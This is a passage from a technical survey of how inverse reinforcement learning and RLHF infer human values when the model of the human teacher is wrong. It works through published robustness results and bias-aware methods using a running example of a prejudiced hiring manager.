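Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes a and then acts optimally. Her errors can otherwise have any pattern, including a systematic one. Suppose her bias towards her old university is worth 0.5 and the applicant from elsewhere is better by 1. She still picks the better applicant 62% of the time, so the learner ranks the two correctly. If the better applicant is better by only 0.3, the same bias makes her pick the wrong one 55% of the time, and the learner ranks them wrongly too. A large pile of files contains many close pairs, so even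 a mild bias will break the condition somewhere. The prejudice against A's accent breaks it even where the gap in merit is 1.

The strict standard tolerates much less. The teacher has to be noisily rational after all, and the learner can be wrong only about b:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(b × Q(s, a)), with the same b in every situation.

A manager who is less careful in the evening than in the morning, but is always more likely to pick the better applicant, passes the lenient test but fails this one.

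Learners that assume the teacher chooses perfectly, as Ng and Russell's algorithms did, are not robust to any misspecification. None of the common models is robust to a mistake about the teacher's discount rate or about what she thinks her actions will lead to. The learner makes the second mistake if the manager believes a weekend certificate takes two years and the learner assumes she knows it takes a weekend. Skalse and Abate found the result on discounting surprising, since researchers often pick the rate more or less arbitrarily.

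Both standards are all-or-nothing, so a slightly wrong reward function fails just as a completely wrong one does. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but left the question for later work.

### How small an error can do damage

The later work was their own, and it contradicted the presumption, at least in the worst case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance d between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and close to 0.5 for almost any two reward functions picked at random. The core of their definition is that an assumed planner is robust to degree ε if

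p(R̂) = p′(R) implies d(R̂, R) ≤ ε.

If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the consequences of actions, provably no guarantee with ε below 0.5 is possible. The inferred reward function can then be about as far from the true one as a random guess would be.

For example, suppose the manager is deciding whether to take on a trainee, who will be a burden this month and a help next month. Her monthly discount factor is 0.95, but the learner assumes it is 0.96. The trainee is actually worth −18 to her now and +20 next month, so the total is −18 + 0.95 × 20 = 1, which the learner can tell from her choices. The learner might attribute to her the values −18.2 and +20, which total 1 with its discount factor and 0.8 with hers. But −959 and +1,000 also total 1 with a factor of 0.96, so they fit her choices equally well. With her real discount factor they total −9, so if these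 were her values, she should turn the trainee away.

The error is 0.01 times the later reward, so it gets large only if the learner considers enormous rewards that almost cancel. A learner that allowed no single reward above 20 would be wrong by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates in a way like this might avoid the worst cases. The hard part is doing so without excluding the teacher's actual values.

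They also ask about errors of any other kind, provided that the teacher's behaviour never differs from the assumed behaviour by more than some small amount δ. A learner can guarantee an error of at most ε if and only if

d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies distance(p(R₁), p(R₂)) > δ.

This condition requires people with very different values to behave noticeably differently. No planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward, such as the noisily rational planner, meets it for any ε below 1. A finite sample of the teacher's behaviour causes the same trouble as a wrong model, because the learner then knows that behaviour only approximately.

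This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores how much is at stake. Suppose one manager values A above B by 0.01 and another values B above A by 0.01. With b = 1, the first picks A 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so a modelling error of half a percentage point is enough for the learner to mistake one for the other. Because they rank the applicants in opposite ways, the distance between their reward functions is 1, the maximum. Yet either manager would lose only 0.01 in value per decision from the mistake. The result on discounting is harder to dismiss, because there the learner can be wrong about a choice that matters.

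Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more hopeful. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ and measure the learner's error as the squared distance between its estimate θ̂ and the true θ. They measure the error in the model of the teacher by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the teacher's actual actions.

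Their bad news applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering a car. For any data set and any assumed model, they can construct a teacher whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but for whom

‖θ̂ − θ‖² > ½ × the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

The construction changes the teacher's behaviour only at the actions that appear in the data. A driver who behaved this way would be very likely to turn the wheel by exactly the recorded angle and very unlikely to turn it even slightly further. Hong and colleagues think such a teacher is improbable, which seems right.

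The good news needs a condition that they call strong log-concavity. As a function of θ, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downward everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has lost favour as a reward rises must not regain it as the reward rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream should not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under this condition,

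average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

so a better model of the teacher gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

For a choice between two applicants, c can be at most 0.25, so the factor 2/c is at least 8. If the manager's prejudice had only lowered her preference for A from 73% to 70%, the divergence would be about 0.002, and the learner would infer a gap of 0.85, close to the true 1. With her actual prejudice, the divergence is about 0.61 and the squared error is 5.7. The bound allows an error of that size because it guarantees only that small mistakes about the teacher have small effects, and the learner's mistake about the manager is large.

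Hong and colleagues also ran experiments on grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. With several simulated biases and with real human players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. But they found a simple navigation problem in which the log-concavity condition fails.

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the values of −959 and +1,000 that caused the problem in the trainee example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems. They also object to squared distance because it can be small between reward functions that disagree about everything, as with the two nearly indifferent managers. It can also be large between a reward function and the same function multiplied by 100, even though multiplying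 by 100 changes no preferences.

Squared distance seems the better guide for drawing up a shortlist, since swapping two nearly equal applicants does little harm. It is a worse guide if the assistant will apply what it has learned in a new environment, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments would magnify even a small error in the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for new environments, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the weights cannot exceed a known limit. If the learner has the wrong model of the expert, such as a wrong b, the guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimum. That added error would be substantial for the manager, who loses 0.8 out of every 1 at stake between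 A and B.

### Options she never had and facts the learner never saw

A learner can also be right about how the manager chooses and wrong about what she was choosing from. The standard model divides each option's weight by the total for all the options on offer, which researchers call the choice set C:

P(a) = exp(b × r(a)) / Σ exp(b × r(c)), summed over every c in C.

Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but a system fault keeps A's file from reaching the manager. With b = 1, she picks B 73% of the time and C 27%. If the learner assumes she had all three files, its best explanation for her never picking A is that A is far worse than B or C, so it ranks the strongest applicant last.

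Other mistakes about the options are harmless. Suppose the manager saw all three files, but the learner doesn't know C was there and studies only the occasions when she picked A or B. The learner still infers the right gap between A and B, because in this model the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) classified such mistakes in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* and also found that some neither help nor harm on average. Skalse and Abate, describing that work, note that others can be catastrophic.

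The learner may also lack information that the teacher had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the data set leaves out blood pressure. A learner using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time. An assistant that acted on this would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

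Benac and colleagues respond by asking how much information would have to be missing for the experts' decisions to look nearly optimal. They give each episode n, such as one patient's course of treatment, a set of hidden numbers zₙ that can alter the reward for that episode, and then look for the smallest such numbers that explain the decisions:

minimise Σ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σ‖actual action − best action given zₙ‖ ≤ ζ,

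where ζ is the mismatch they are willing to accept. The method first fits a single reward function to the recorded data in the usual way. It then freezes that function and lets the hidden numbers account only for what is left over. Benac and colleagues tested it on simulated navigation, a simulator of cancer treatment and records from intensive care. They report that the hidden numbers grew in proportion to how much information was missing. The method does not recover the missing information. It estimates the least that could be missing if the doctors know what they are doing.

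That last assumption is reasonable for many doctors but would be poor for the manager. Given enough hidden numbers, the method can make any sequence of choices look optimal, and it would treat her prejudice as knowledge about B that was not in the file. Sometimes she would have such knowledge, for instance if she had phoned a former employer. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether to trust her judgement or assume the files are complete.

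### Returning every reward function that fits

A more cautious learner could assume less and give up on finding a single answer. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model how a teacher errs at all. They ask only for an upper limit ε on how much her errors cost her, and keep every reward function that respects it:

Reg(π, R) ≤ ε.

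Reg is the regret from the previous section, applied to the teacher's own policy π. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose there are two applicants, A and B, and the manager picks B 80% of the time. If A is better, she loses 0.8 of the gap between them on average, and if B is better, she loses 0.2 of it. The learner keeps every reward function under which her average loss is at most ε. With ε at 0.1, it keeps those for which rA − rB lies between −0.5 and 0.125. If by her own standards A deserves 0.75 and B deserves 0.25, the true gap is 0.5, which is outside that range. Her prejudice then loses her 0.4 on average, so the learner has to raise ε to at least 0.4 to include the true reward function. At 0.4 the range is −1 to 0.5, which also includes every reward function that favours B.

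An answer that wide reflects the uncertainty but gives the assistant little guidance. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) found similarly wide bounds on an AI agent's preferences in situations where nobody had observed it. In one example, a medical AI encounters patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Its preference for one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its past behaviour doesn't determine which treatment it would prefer.

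For any ε, the set also contains the reward function that gives everything the same value. No choice can be a mistake under that function, so no behaviour can rule it out. The manager who wants nothing, described in the impossibility result, is a slightly different form of the same case.

Kim and colleagues shrink the set by adding teachers. Each teacher adds a constraint, and only reward functions that satisfy every constraint remain. None of the teachers has to be nearly optimal, provided that their combined coverage is broad enough and their constraints are tight enough. A single teacher's feedback reflects only her own mistakes. If the manager marks the same two files another thousand times with the same prejudice, the learner gains no new constraint.

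The paper's main experiment uses a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, each of which can carry a traveller to another square. Each teacher knows about one portal and ignores the other nineteen. The score is how much the truly best route would lose under the learned reward function, so zero is ideal. The paper's method scored 0.389 with one teacher and 0.043 with all twenty. A standard method that models the teachers as noisily rational went from 0.564 to 0.550, so it learned almost nothing from the nineteen additional teachers.

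In a second experiment, a small language model learned to judge solutions to arithmetic problems from up to five teachers, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. The model preferred the best solution to a slightly flawed one 64% of the time with one teacher and 75% with five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These figures do not measure the size of the set. In the grid experiment, Kim and colleagues picked the reward function in the set that most favoured the teachers over a baseline policy, which the researchers assumed was much worse. This choice excludes the reward function that values everything equally, but it brings back an assumption about the teachers, that they care about what they do better than the baseline. In the language-model experiment, the researchers trained with a related objective and tested a single learned model. Neither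 experiment shows how much the other candidates differed from the selected one, which a cautious assistant would need to know.

The method also depends on ε, because a value too low for even one teacher can make the set exclude the truth, much as the wrong choice model did. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while checking how well the result performs on a validation test. This check is easy on a grid with a known best route. For the manager, somebody would first have to find a way to score shortlists without relying on her marks.

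## Methods that learn the teacher's biases along with the values

A learner that assumes the wrong kind of error can infer the opposite of what the teacher values, and one that assumes almost nothing about her errors learns very little. Some researchers have tried approaches in between, in which they list the kinds of error a person might make, or build a model flexible enough to represent many kinds, and let the learner infer both which errors the teacher makes and what she wants. Someone still has to decide what counts as an error, and the methods differ mainly in where that decision is made.

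### Temptation as part of the planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled a person who may hold false beliefs and who discounts the future hyperbolically. An outcome worth u to her that is d steps away counts, at the moment she chooses, for

u / (1 + kd),

where k measures her impatience. Take k = 1 and a person who values a doughnut at 6 and a salad at 10. She is at the door of the doughnut shop, three steps from the salad. The doughnut counts for 6 and the salad for 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. Six steps earlier, the doughnut counted for 6/7, or 0.86, and the salad for 10/10, or 1.0, so she set out for the salad.

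A learner that assumes consistent discounting multiplies each outcome by a fixed factor g for every step of delay. At the door, it compares 6 for the doughnut with 10g³ for the salad. Six steps earlier, it compares 6g⁶ with 10g⁹. Both sides have been multiplied by g⁶, so the same option should be better at both points, and the learner has to treat either her route or her purchase as a random mistake. If it relies on her purchase, it will infer that she prefers doughnuts. An assistant using that result would order her a doughnut first thing in the morning, when she would rather have the salad.

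A learner that knows the hyperbolic formula can use both her decision to set out for the salad and her decision to stop for the doughnut. Suppose it knows that k is 1 and that the doughnut is worth 6, and has to infer the salad's value u. She set out for the salad, so u/10 was greater than 6/7, which puts u above 8.6 and means she values the salad more than the doughnut. She stopped for the doughnut, so u/4 was less than 6, which puts u below 24.

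Whether she takes that route at all depends on whether she foresees her own weakness. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who expects her later self to weigh things as she does now, from a sophisticated planner, who knows that her later self will feel the temptation at full strength. Their learner doesn't know which type a person is, or whether she discounts at all. It also doesn't know her utilities, her beliefs about which shops are open, her k or her b. It considers combinations of all these and applies Bayes' rule:

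P(combination | actions) ∝ P(actions | combination) × P(combination).

A combination of values and biases becomes more probable if a person with that combination would have been likely to act as the teacher did. Before seeing any actions, the learner treats all values within fixed limits as equally likely.

In the tests, simulated people walk around a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe but stops at a doughnut branch on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer. The learner infers that Alice is either very erratic or a naive planner who values the cafe somewhat more than doughnuts. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnuts, as a sophisticated planner would. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she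 may have been heading there without knowing that it was closed. The learner then has to assign probabilities to temptation, false belief and noise as explanations for her route.

Evans and colleagues also showed the learner three walks by one person. She ate doughnuts on two of them and took Beth's detour to the cafe on the other. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. A learner without a model of temptation inferred that she prefers doughnuts, and had to treat the detour as noise.

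They then asked people to interpret the same kinds of behaviour. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had seen earlier walks suggesting a liking for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The learner also ranked those explanations higher. In a third, 50 people saw the three walks with two doughnuts, and 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe.

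That last figure is close to the learner's 0.59, but it is weak evidence. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the people may have been evenly split, and the share of people who give an answer is not a degree of confidence in it. The figure does count against the idea that people judge preferences by tallying meals, since a tally would have favoured the doughnuts.

The model's central assumption is that u is what the walker values and that the factor 1/(1 + kd) is a flaw in how she pursues it. Her behaviour does not establish this, because the same walks would fit a person who has one set of values at a distance and another at the door, with neither taking priority. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and most people would agree that the wish is the better guide to what this person values. Agreement with human judges shows that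 the model and the judges share such assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs another standard for judging its algorithms.

Skalse and Abate proved that even the right discounting formula is generally not enough to identify the policy that would be best for the walker. For example, suppose an option gives her x now and y one step later. With k = 1, she values it at x + y/2, and suppose her choices show that this value is 1. She might be gaining 11 now and losing 20 later, or losing 9 now and gaining 20 later. Without discounting, the first option leaves her 9 worse off and the second leaves her 11 better off, so an assistant that served her undiscounted values would need to know which one she faced. Observing her choice one step earlier would give a second equation, but that step usually has its own reward, which adds another unknown.

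The same ambiguity is harmless for a person who discounts consistently, if her own discounting sets the standard. If two bargains have equal discounted totals at one moment, their totals are also equal at every earlier moment, so she would always be right to treat them alike.

### Learning the planner from examples

The learner in the doughnut experiments chooses from a short list of biases that its designers wrote down, and a real person's mistakes may not be on that list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early but misses the deadline because he wrongly expected the work to take two weeks. A learner that could explain his behavior only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he could write it again.

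They therefore tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map of an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. The learner can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies match the teacher's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

If the learner adjusts both freely, it runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher plans in the same way in all similar environments, which excludes some of the strange planners but not the one that reverses every reward. So they tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm:

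- **Somebody knows the teacher's rewards for some tasks.** The learner trains the network on those tasks, freezes it, and uses it to infer her rewards in the other tasks.
- **The teacher is close to optimal.** The learner trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner and uses it to make a first guess at her rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together, starting from there.

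They tested both on random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Six simulated teachers planned without noise. One was optimal, one was a naive hyperbolic discounter, one was a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one saw only a few steps ahead, and the last two were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about where their moves would take them. Another six planned in the same ways but with random errors. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The first two columns average the published scores for the six teachers in each group.

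| Learner | Teachers without noise | Teachers with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal teacher | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learns the planner from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planning, assumes near-optimality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But for the teachers without noise, assuming that they were optimal worked just as well, although five of the six were biased. Much of the average gain came from not having to know in advance whether the teacher was noisy. Learning a bias helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The algorithm with known rewards scored about 99% for these teachers, while assuming noisy rationality scored 77% for the naive version and 75%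 for the sophisticated one.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the teacher's biases mattered little in this task, because a teacher who eventually reaches the best square and stays there shows the learner nearly everything it needs, even if she takes an odd route.

Shah and colleagues also found that the network's approximate planning lowered scores more than learning the teacher's biases raised them. When they replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, the score for the optimal teacher rose from 87%, under the algorithm with known rewards, to 98%. The exact calculation also did better for the biased teachers without noise, even though it had the wrong model of them. It did far worse for most of the noisy ones, so the finding does not hold for every teacher. The researchers expected better networks to help, and recommended meanwhile combining flexible learning with what is already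 known about human bias.

Joint training needed the near-optimal start and scored about 3% without it. Yet the version without that start was the best at predicting the optimal teacher's moves in mazes with the same rewards and different walls. It got 72% of her moves right, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimality. The exact calculation predicted only 26%, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it recovered her rewards almost perfectly. This is a small example of what Christiano warned about, since the learner that best predicted the teacher's moves learned almost nothing about what she wanted.

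Both solutions depend on someone's judgement about the teacher. For the manager, known rewards would require someone to establish the proper ranking of a set of files without relying on her marks. That person would decide whether a degree from her own university counts as merit, and the learner would apply the decision to every other file. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a single planner very strong, because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. A manager might be fair about accountants but prejudiced about salespeople, and a learner that modelled her planning from the accountants' files would mistake her prejudice about salespeople for a preference.

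### What a known bias can reveal

*Human irrationality* measured how much worse a learner does when its model of the teacher is wrong. It also found that a learner that models the teacher's bias correctly can learn more about her values from biased behaviour than it would from rational behaviour.

Its main example is a driver who wants to move into a lane between two slower cars without losing speed. If she plans far enough ahead, she merges and stays there, whether she cares a little about speed or a lot. If she is shortsighted, she merges when she cares a little about speed but swings off the road to overtake the car in front when she cares a lot. A learner that correctly models her as shortsighted can therefore infer from her behaviour how strongly she prefers speed.

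The simulation used four possible weights on speed, which the learner initially treated as equally likely. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the learner was almost as uncertain as before. After watching one who planned three steps ahead, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely weights.

A simpler version of the argument uses only two options. Suppose the manager prefers applicant A to applicant B, and the difference in reward is either 1 or 3. If she never made a mistake, she would always pick A, and the learner could not tell whether the difference was 1 or 3. If she is noisily rational with b = 1, she picks A 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so the learner could work out the difference from enough repeated choices.

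On randomly generated decision problems, every kind of irrationality but one had at least one setting that helped the learner more than rational behaviour did, but many other settings were worse than rational behaviour, particularly the extreme ones. The learner in these tests also knew the bias exactly, although approximate knowledge helped too. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, as did a learner that knew the person was shortsighted but used the wrong formula for it.

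The researchers simulated people partly because they had no way to check a real person's values. They could have asked volunteers to write down their reward functions, but the same biases might have affected those answers. In the simulation, they decided that the driver's shortsightedness was a mistake and that rewards beyond her horizon were still part of what she wanted.

A teacher may also make mistakes because she is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches many kinds of films before discovering that she most enjoys thrillers. A recommender that assumed her early choices reflected settled tastes would misjudge her. The paper presents theorems about what a learner could recover under two models of such a viewer, and includes no experiments.

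Under the weaker model, the value she loses per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. The learner can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting that she likes her last choice best. If each film is worth between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most 1 more in total than she does. But it cannot recover the rest of her preferences. Suppose she watches nothing but thrillers. She loses nothing either if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, or if all films are equally good. However many thrillers she watches, any estimate will be wrong in at least one of these cases by at least half the distance between the two reward functions.

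The other model has her choose with noisy rationality according to her current estimate of each option, while those estimates approach the truth. Now her lapses carry information. The learner counts how often she has chosen each option and computes

estimate for option a = (ln pₐ − average of ln p over all the options) / b,

where pₐ is the share of her choices that went to a. If she has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and b is 1, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early experiments distort these numbers, but less and less. Suppose she began with ten films of each kind and then chose 270 films at those rates. The estimated gap between thrillers and comedies would be 0.64, when her settled choices imply 0.69.

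Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the learner's average error goes to zero if the teacher's does. The guarantee is weak for options she rarely chooses, and it requires knowing b. It also assumes that her true reward function never changes and that her early choices came from ignorance of her own tastes. If watching fifty thrillers gave her a taste for them, the model would wrongly treat her as having liked them from the beginning.

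### Limited attention and limited foresight

More recent models describe what goes on in a person's head in greater detail. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver cannot attend to everything on the road. She forms a simplified picture C of the scene, containing only some of the objects, and then drives as well as anyone could if the picture were complete. Before setting off, she selects a picture with probability

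P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − n(C) + H(C)).

V(C) is the reward she can expect if she drives by that picture, n(C) is the number of objects in it, and H(C) is her bias towards noticing or ignoring particular kinds of object.

Suppose a driver learned in a warm place and has a bias of −10 against noticing ice. Adding an ice patch to her mental picture of the road carries a penalty of 1 for the extra object and 10 for the bias, so she will probably notice the ice only if overlooking it would lose her more than 11. In one of their scenes, a driver with this bias drives over the first of two ice patches but avoids the second, where she could slide into parked cars. With a bias of −100, she drives over both.

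Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to estimate the biases from 125 drives each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but poorer for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was 100, and no bias was stronger than 50, so most drivers would notice the cars whatever their bias. The parked-car bias was therefore hard to estimate, as is any bias that seldom changes a person's behaviour.

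They also gave a standard learner, which assumed full attention, the behaviour of a driver who overlooked ice. They told the learner the true rewards and penalties and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate. The best-fitting driver was much more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach her destination. She also mostly used one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. This does not contradict the result that an unrestricted reward function can fit almost any behaviour, because the learner had only a few numbers to adjust. It shows that a short list of preferences may be a poor substitute for a model of attention.

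A more realistic test used 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. The method estimated three biases that depended on how other vehicles were moving, and its estimates tracked the true values after about 12 minutes of driving per driver. But the drivers were again artificial, and they followed the same model the learner used to interpret them. Nobody has yet shown that the method recovers the biases of real drivers.

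The learner in these tests also knew the driver's reward function, so it inferred only her biases. Assuming a known reward function is reasonable for driving, since almost all drivers want to avoid hitting parked cars, and it lets the learner treat every departure from good driving as a failure of attention. For the manager, the learner would need to know how much a strong reference should count before it could check whether she overlooks references.

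Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred the rewards of real people in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They note that people look only a limited distance ahead, and that the distance varies with the situation. Their method learns one reward function and several policies for pursuing it, each trained with a different number of steps of explicit foresight and a learned estimate of what comes later. Another network assigns each policy a probability based on the situation, so the model can plan two steps ahead beside a moving car and ten steps ahead on an empty road.

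They tested it on 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. On episodes kept out of training, the method correctly predicted 65% of moves in the pedestrian task and 72% in the driving task. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 55% and 63%. A model that copied the participants' behaviour without inferring any reward did better than both, at 69% and 79%.

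The estimates of what people wanted changed much less. The rewards inferred by the new method had an average correlation with those from the standard method of about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task. For rewards from two training runs of the new method, the correlations were about 0.80 and 0.87. Better predictions therefore came mostly from a better account of how people plan. The standard assumption may have done little harm to the inferred rewards in these tasks, or both methods may have made similar mistakes. The participants' moves are not enough to tell which.

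Kim and colleagues checked their inferences against questionnaires. More anxious participants showed less variation in inferred foresight, with a correlation of about −0.3, but after allowing for how well people scored, this result could easily have been chance. More impulsive participants changed their foresight more when close to a vehicle, but on the crossing task this could also have been chance. The link was stronger on the highway task, but the measure of foresight there varied considerably between training runs.

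The method separates values from planning by assuming that a person has the same reward function in every situation. If a pedestrian steps back as a car approaches, the method can explain this by a change in how far ahead she looks. A model without this assumption could instead explain it by her caring more about safety when danger is close than when it is far away. The assumption seems sensible for crossing a road, but it would be much less safe for a manager who prefers inventive applicants in the morning and dependable ones in the evening.

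### Giving less weight to suspect answers

In RLHF, modelling how a person arrived at each answer would be a large undertaking, since the answers can concern anything. Horter and colleagues instead keep the usual choice model and vary the reliability b from one answer to the next. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the response the teacher chose reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

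b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which b falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. This k is unrelated to impatience. The estimate depends on which response she chose, so a teacher who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps her full influence.

The manager picks B over A 80% of the time because of A's accent, so ordinary training infers a gap of −1.39 when the true gap is +1. Suppose the language model gives D = 0.9 whenever she picks B and D = 0.1 whenever she picks A. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, b is 0.018 for her choices of B and 0.982 for her choices of A. Fitting the same record with these values gives a gap of about +3.3. The sign is now right, so the assistant would shortlist A, but the estimate is about as far from the true gap as before.

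The calculation did not use the true gap of 1, so it would give the same +3.3 if B really were better and the manager had chosen B for good reasons that the language model mistook for prejudice. If she had picked B every time, there would be no trusted choices of A to outweigh the suspect choices of B, so the method would reduce the influence of her prejudice but could not reverse it.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers. One has 205 questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, and the other has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. They paired a correct or less biased answer with a biased one and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, without collecting judgements from people. They report that models trained with the adjusted b were significantly less likely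 to prefer biased answers than models trained without it, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

The judge also needed correcting, because for some biases it consistently mistook the correct answer for the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the judge's verdicts. They chose the k and θ that best separated correct answers from biased ones on a validation set. The labels supply the normative assumption, which is hard to dispute for textbook fallacies because probability theory determines which answer is right.

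They left out the questions about stereotyping because they considered it a social bias rather than a cognitive one. Stereotyping accounts for most of what is wrong with the manager's marks. No theorem determines how much an accent or an old university should count, so someone would have to specify the correct answers before a judge could flag her choices.

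## How far one person's feedback contradicts itself, and what training makes of it

Nearly all of these methods assume that a teacher's choices reflect one set of values, however badly she pursues them. A standard reward model gives each option a single score, so when her answers contradict each other, training has to treat some of them as errors.

### Two moods and one score

The manager prefers inventive A in the morning and dependable B in the evening. A model trained on her feedback scores the two equally only if she does the same amount of marking at both times. If she does 70% of it in the evening and is still 90% consistent within each half of the day, she picks A in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of comparisons, and the model scores B higher by 0.66.

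Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put this in general terms. Write r(A | s) for the value of A to a person in state s, and σ for the standard choice formula, which turns a gap in value into a probability. The reward model then has to fit

P(A chosen over B) = average over s of σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

Training on all of a manager's choices together averages her choice probabilities rather than the strengths of her preferences. Suppose she prefers A by 3 in the morning and B by 1 in the evening, an average gap of 1 in A's favour. She picks A 95% of the time in the morning and 27% in the evening, or 61% overall, which gives a fitted gap of only 0.45. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so averaging probabilities loses most of the extra strength of her morning preference.

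Opposite moods can also lead the reward model to score a compromise candidate highest. A third candidate, C, is a competent all-rounder worth 0.5 to her in both moods. A is worth 2 in the morning and −2 in the evening, and B is the reverse. Overall, she picks C over A 55% of the time, C over B 55% of the time, and A and B equally often. The reward model therefore scores C 0.21 above the other two, and the assistant shortlists someone she ranks second in both moods, which she may or may not be happy with. The three scores reproduce her percentages exactly, so her two moods can't be detected from how well the model fits. A model that also received the time of each mark could separate them, but the standard one receives only the files and the mark.

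### Going round in a circle

Now suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 75% of comparisons, and makes equally many comparisons of each pair. If the three scores start equal, raising A's score improves the prediction for A against B but worsens the one for C against A by the same amount. The same is true of B and C, so training leaves the scores equal and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 75%. This time the misfit shows in the average penalty per comparison, which is 0.69, whereas a model that could predict each pair separately would reduce it to 0.56.

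The tie disappears if she sees some pairs more often than others, so whoever selects the pairs determines which applicant comes first. Suppose she compares A with B 200 times, B with C 200 times and C with A only 20 times. The best-fitting scores put A 0.81 above B and B 0.81 above C, which predicts that she will choose A over C 83% of the time, but she chose C in 15 of those 20 comparisons.

A model can represent the cycle if it scores pairs of options instead of single ones. It takes both files as input and produces a number s(A, B), with s(B, A) = −s(A, B), so that

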